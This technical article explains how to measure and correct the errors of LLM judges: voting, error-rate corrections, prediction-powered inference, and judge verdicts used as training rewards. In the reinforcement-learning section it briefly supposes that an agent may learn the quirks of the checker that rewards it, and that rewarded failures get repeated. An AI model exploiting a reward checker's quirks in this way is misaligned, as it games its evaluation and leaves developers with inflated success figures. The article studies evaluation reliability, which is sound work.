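One run: 80 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 87

Majority of three: 80 + 10 × 0.648 + 10 × 0.028 ≈ 86.8

Two single runs would disagree on 6.6 answers on average, while two majority votes would disagree on only 5.1. A developer who looked only at consistency would conclude that voting had improved the judge.

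The same unevenness explains why voting stabilised Yagubyan's judges so slowly. A single run at temperature 1 matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to only about 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven. Three would have been enough for 95% if every task had been equally uncertain, but most of the uncertainty came from nearly tied tasks, where each extra vote helps very little.

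If the model allows it, lowering the temperature gives consistent verdicts with fewer runs. At temperature 0, a single run matched the judge's own most common verdict about 95% of the time, averaged over the two judges. That is about as good as eleven votes at temperature 1, although the two figures use different majorities. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs even at temperature 0, but the estimates of how much voting helps come from runs at temperature 1, and voting has much less room to help when a judge nearly always gives the same verdict.

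### When repeated runs are worth the cost

Repeated runs are most useful when a single verdict has consequences, such as deciding whether an agent's change to a customer's account should stand. The judge doesn't need three runs every time. If the first two agree, a third can't change the majority, so a developer can request it only when they differ. The average number of runs is then:

2 + 2p(1 − p)

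If each run is right with probability p = 0.9, using a third run only when the first two disagree takes 2.18 runs on average and gives the same verdict as always taking the majority of three. When the first two runs disagree, asking a person may be better than running the judge again. The judge is often almost evenly split on such items, and at p = 0.6 a majority of three is only 5 percentage points more likely to be right than one run.

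For an average score, grading more answers usually helps more than grading the same ones again. If a judge scores n answers k times each, the variance of the average is:

Variance = (B + W / k) / n

B is the variance between answers, which reflects real differences in quality, and W is the variance between repeated scores of the same answer. In Yagubyan's study, where the judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, B made up 55% of the total and W 45%. With the total set to 1, 200 judgments could therefore give:

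100 answers scored twice: (0.55 + 0.45 / 2) / 100 = 0.0078

200 answers scored once: (0.55 + 0.45) / 200 = 0.0050

Even unlimited repeats on 100 answers would only reduce the variance to 0.0055. Most benchmarks contain answers of more varied quality than this study did, which makes B larger and repeats even less useful. But when new answers are hard to obtain, such as when an agent needs hours to complete one task, judging the same run again may be the only practical way to reduce the noise.

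Running the judge twice on a sample of items also takes little compute and shows how much its verdicts vary, which is particularly useful if the model doesn't let users set the temperature. But more runs can't fix a judge that is consistently wrong, as GPT-4.1-mini was on many of the tau2-bench episodes.

Extra runs can be more informative if something differs between them. Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten tasks with each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge. The votes on some of these tasks were nearly tied, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who can run a judge several times will probably learn more by varying the wording, the order of the answers or the model than by repeating the same request.

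## What a judge's errors do to a reported score

A judge's false passes raise a published pass rate, and its false fails lower it. The size of the error depends on the judge's sensitivity, or recall (the share of right answers it passes), and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails).

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The fire-safety judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. With those values, the formula gives:

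| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | +1.4 points |
| 18% | 17.9% | −0.1 points |
| 50% | 44.1% | −5.9 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | −13.2 points |

The same judge slightly overrates a weak system and badly underrates a strong one, because a strong system gives it more right answers to reject. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

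If this judge passes 50% of a system's answers:

True rate = (0.5 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818 ≈ 57%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues recently proposed it for LLM judges.

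The denominator, 0.818 here, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the observed gap between their scores is J times the true gap, so this judge would shrink a 10-point lead to 8.2 points but leave their ranking unchanged.

The correction can also give impossible results. This judge should never pass more than 85% of any large set of answers, so an observed rate of 90% would imply a true rate of 106%. In that case, the error rates probably came from answers unlike the ones being graded.

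### Uncertainty from the human labels

The two error rates are themselves estimates from a sample that people labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

Variance = [p(1 − p) / n + t² × s(1 − s) / r + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c) / w] / J²

The judge passed a share p of n answers, and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s is estimated from r right answers in the labelled sample, and the specificity c from w wrong ones. The formula divides by J², so halving J doubles the margin of error if everything else stays the same.

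Suppose the fire-safety judge passes 50% of 1,000 answers, and people label another 200 randomly chosen answers from the same system. Each margin below is half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

| Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | ±3.1 points, but about 7 points too low |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | ±4.6 points |

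The raw pass rate has the smallest margin and is the only one of the four that is systematically wrong. The correction removes that systematic error, but the corrected estimate is barely more precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. Having the judge grade a million answers would only reduce the corrected estimate's margin to about 5 points, because the judge's error rates would still come from the same 200 labels.

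Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge to adjust for a labelled sample that happens to be easier or harder than the rest:

Estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

If people pass 60% of the labelled sample, and the judge passes 53% of it but only 50% of the other answers, the sample was probably a little too easy. With λ = 0.67, the estimate is 60 + 0.67 × (50 − 53) = 58%.

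PPI++, a later version, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is nearly the same as one from the human labels alone. In the example above, getting the same margin of 4.6 points without a judge would take about 440 human labels instead of 200. Fiedler cites a 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues that also found PPI++ more efficient than the older correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

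*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's AICET research centre, describes a regression model fitted to predict and remove judges' bias. It reports that the model's largest error dropped sharply as the model received more human-labelled data.

### When the judge treats two systems differently

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system avoids the expense of labelling a new sample each time, but it can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 57%. The judge passes 85% of A's right answers but 95% of B's, perhaps because B's wording is closer to the reference answers. The judge's specificity is 0.968 for both.

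| | True rate | Observed rate | Rate corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60.0% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| System B | 57.0% | 55.5% | 64.0% |

A is better, but B appears to lead by about 3 points before the correction and by 4 points after it. Dividing by J enlarges the whole gap, including the part that comes from the judge's unequal treatment.

Fiedler found a much larger reversal with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

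| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made the wrong conclusion look stronger. Only PPI++ identified the better model, and it still overstated the lead. Its two estimates are so close that they may mostly reflect the human-labelled sample, which PPI++ relies on when the judge is poor.

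These judges were very poor. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were nearly worthless. A better judge would do less damage, but unequal treatment also occurs with stronger judges and on tasks other than biology questions. On AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o overcounted successes much more for some agents than for others.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J separately for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. A shared correction can mislead even when that difference is close to zero. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the data were compatible with equal values of J, but the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 6 to 9 points. With PPI++, the estimated gap was less than one point.

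### Which measures predict a correct ranking

Developers often care more about which agent is best than about its exact success rate. Wang, Gu and colleagues used MobileJudgeBench, their set of phone-agent runs, to find out which measures of a judge's quality predict good rankings. They combined six designs with five models to make 30 judges. They then compared each judge's estimated success rates for 24 agent-benchmark pairs with the human figures to see which judges came closest.

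| Measure of the judge | Correlation with a correct ranking | Correlation with the error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

In the last column, a more negative number is better because it means judges with high scores made smaller errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1) / 2, so it contains the same information as Youden's J. The confidence intervals for the top three measures overlap almost completely, and the study gives no strong reason to prefer one of them.

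The researchers learned nothing about the rankings from the judges' precision. A judge that passes only the most obvious successes can have high precision, but it will miss many other successes, possibly more for some agents than for others.

The most accurate judge's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking, while less accurate judges moved some entries by as many as 13 places. But the 24 entries come from six benchmarks, so a judge can get part of the ranking right just by scoring agents higher on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Ranking four similar agents on the same tasks would be a harder test.

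### When the verdict is the training reward

Wang, Gu and colleagues also trained four copies of an agent, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS, on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with rule-based checkers. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the actions from rewarded attempts more likely. The checker rewarded one copy, and a different LLM judge, given the same prompt, rewarded each of the other three. The checker then tested all four.

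| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the rewards | Best success rate on easy tasks | Success rate on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The agent trained with the checker scored 9 points higher than the one trained with GPT-5-mini, but that gap probably overstates the benefit of more accurate rewards, because the same checker was used for testing and the agent could have learned its quirks. Comparing the three LLM judges is fairer, and the agents trained with them scored within 6 points of one another.

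GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. Of the attempts GPT-5.2 passed, 93.7% had actually succeeded, compared with 80.2% for Qwen, so Qwen rewarded many more failed attempts. Rewarding a failed attempt teaches the agent to repeat it, whereas a false fail wastes a good attempt. The result on the easy tasks is consistent with this, since the agent trained with GPT-5.2 as its judge scored 2.7 points higher than the one trained with Qwen.

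The evidence is weak, however. The 2.7-point gap is between each agent's best score during training, and the two were tied on the full set of tasks when training ended. Wang, Gu and colleagues call the result suggestive. The single opening bracket that led Huang and colleagues' small judge to pass wrong answers shows more clearly what false passes can do in training.

### Rare failures

Many developers use a judge to search for rare problems, such as a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers contain such a failure and the judge flags all 10. The usefulness of its flags then depends on how often it also flags harmless answers:

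| Share of harmless answers flagged | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

When about one answer in 1,000 is a real failure, a judge that correctly passes 99% of harmless answers still produces ten false alarms for every real failure. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as the failure rate.

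*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges used by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge flags one kind of failure, such as mishandling a crisis or flattering a student, and staff read the flags to decide what to change in the products. A second language model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and disagreed with 94% of them. Separately, a vendor's upgrade to the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could tell that the products had not become worse.

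The company made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** For 16 of the 21 judges, a case is now flagged only if three to five runs of the same model all fail it. The runs stop at the first pass, so most cases need little more than one.
- **Different models.** Each judge now uses whichever of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked best for its task.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require the failure to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response.

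Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False alarms as a share of all checks | 7.6% | 0.09% |

The 21 judges each checked 2,482 cases, for a total of 52,122 checks. After the changes, 43 of these checks (0.08%) found confirmed failures. The false-alarm rate fell to about the same level, so roughly half of the flags were now correct.

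Staff read all 88 flags in the later audit, but in the earlier one they dismissed many flags by fixed rules and may have discarded some real failures. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if 43 of the original 4,002 flags had been correct, that would have been only 1.1%.

The share of flags that were correct averaged 49% but varied widely between judges. The two judges for malformed and cut-off responses raised 30 flags, all correct. The judge for incomplete responses raised 20, all wrong, even though five runs had to agree on each. The other 18 judges raised 38 flags, of which 13 (34%) were correct.

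Repeated runs didn't remove those 20 false alarms, apparently because the judge made the same errors each time. Requiring unanimity works much better against random errors. If a judge wrongly flags a case 10% of the time, independently on each run, three runs will all flag it only 0.1% of the time. Requiring unanimity also means missing some real failures, because a judge that catches a failure 95% of the time on a single run will flag it on all three runs only 86% of the time.

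To check for missed failures, the company wrote 570 blatant examples, and the new judges caught all of them. Some judges were tested on only 12 examples, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Catching blatant failures is also weak evidence that a judge will catch subtle ones. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases they report results on, so the improvement may be smaller in real use. They didn't test the three changes separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the repeated runs.

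Requiring unanimity suits a judge that flags too much. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, however, language models that checked feedback on faulty student programs approved nearly everything. The paper recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges object, and reports that majority voting helped only slightly. A developer has to know which kind of error is more common before choosing a voting rule. MagicSchool can tolerate some missed failures because separate software moderates conversations as they happen, and Rohlfs and colleagues say that their unanimity rule would be wrong for that software.

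### Justifying the replacement of human graders

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a judge can take a human grader's place. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and compares that person's labels and the judge's with those of the remaining people. Whichever label agrees with more of them wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
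3. The researcher calculates the share of items that the judge won and the share that the person won.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε. The tolerance reflects how much cheaper and faster the judge is. The suggested values are 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and adjusts for having run several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

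The average of the judge's shares, called the average advantage probability, can be used to compare judges.

The choice of tolerance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and one person tie on 84, the person wins 10 and the judge wins 6. Counting ties for both, the person scores 94% and the judge 90%, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of about 4 points. The gap is significantly smaller than a tolerance of 20 points, but not significantly smaller than one of 10. If the tolerance is 20 points for experts and 10 for crowd workers, the same labels would justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, which seems backwards unless the expert's time is much more expensive.

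Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed the test on nine of them. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some could pass partly by luck, so a developer who tries many should test the chosen one again on new items. The test also doesn't separate false passes from false fails, so a judge that passes it can still distort a success rate. A sample of 100 items would probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

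Norman and colleagues propose a different procedure, based on their comparison of 21 judges:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to the raw agreement rate.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correctness.
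5. If the judge repeats itself almost perfectly (a reliability above 0.95), check that its position bias is below 10 points before calling it reliable.

Of the 16 judges tested for both properties, two (Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) would fail the last step. If the developer uses public benchmarks, the procedure needs no new human labels, but the results may not apply to the developer's own task. The procedure also leaves out sensitivity and specificity, and its steps on position don't apply to a judge that grades one answer at a time.

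In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output to check its stability, measuring its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, and using several judges. The judges can each score a single criterion, or at least two different models can grade the same output so that growing disagreement between them reveals a problem.

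Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but combining their verdicts may not improve accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The researchers picked that judge for its accuracy on the same items, which gave it an advantage.

Lagonsin's summary gives no number of human labels. A separate page from Google's Chrome for Developers, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, asks for 30 to 50 human-rated examples. A companion page, *Build an expert judge*, advises treating a fail as the event to detect, so that the evaluation measures how many bad outputs the judge catches.

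| Procedure | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | 150 to 300 (at least three people, 50 to 100 items each) |
| Protocol from the 21-judge comparison | No number given; existing benchmark labels are enough |
| Google's October 2026 guidance | No number given in the published summary |
| Chrome's documentation | 30 to 50 rated examples |

Thirty to fifty examples are enough to find an obvious fault in a prompt, but not to correct a pass rate for the judge's errors. If 10% of 40 outputs are bad, the sample contains only four bad outputs, and a judge that catches them all might still catch only 40% of bad outputs overall. Measuring a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 points takes roughly 200 right answers, and measuring specificity takes a separate set of wrong ones. When wrong answers are rare, a developer can collect them faster by having people label extra answers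 that the judge failed, but then has to weight the results to reflect how often the judge fails answers overall.
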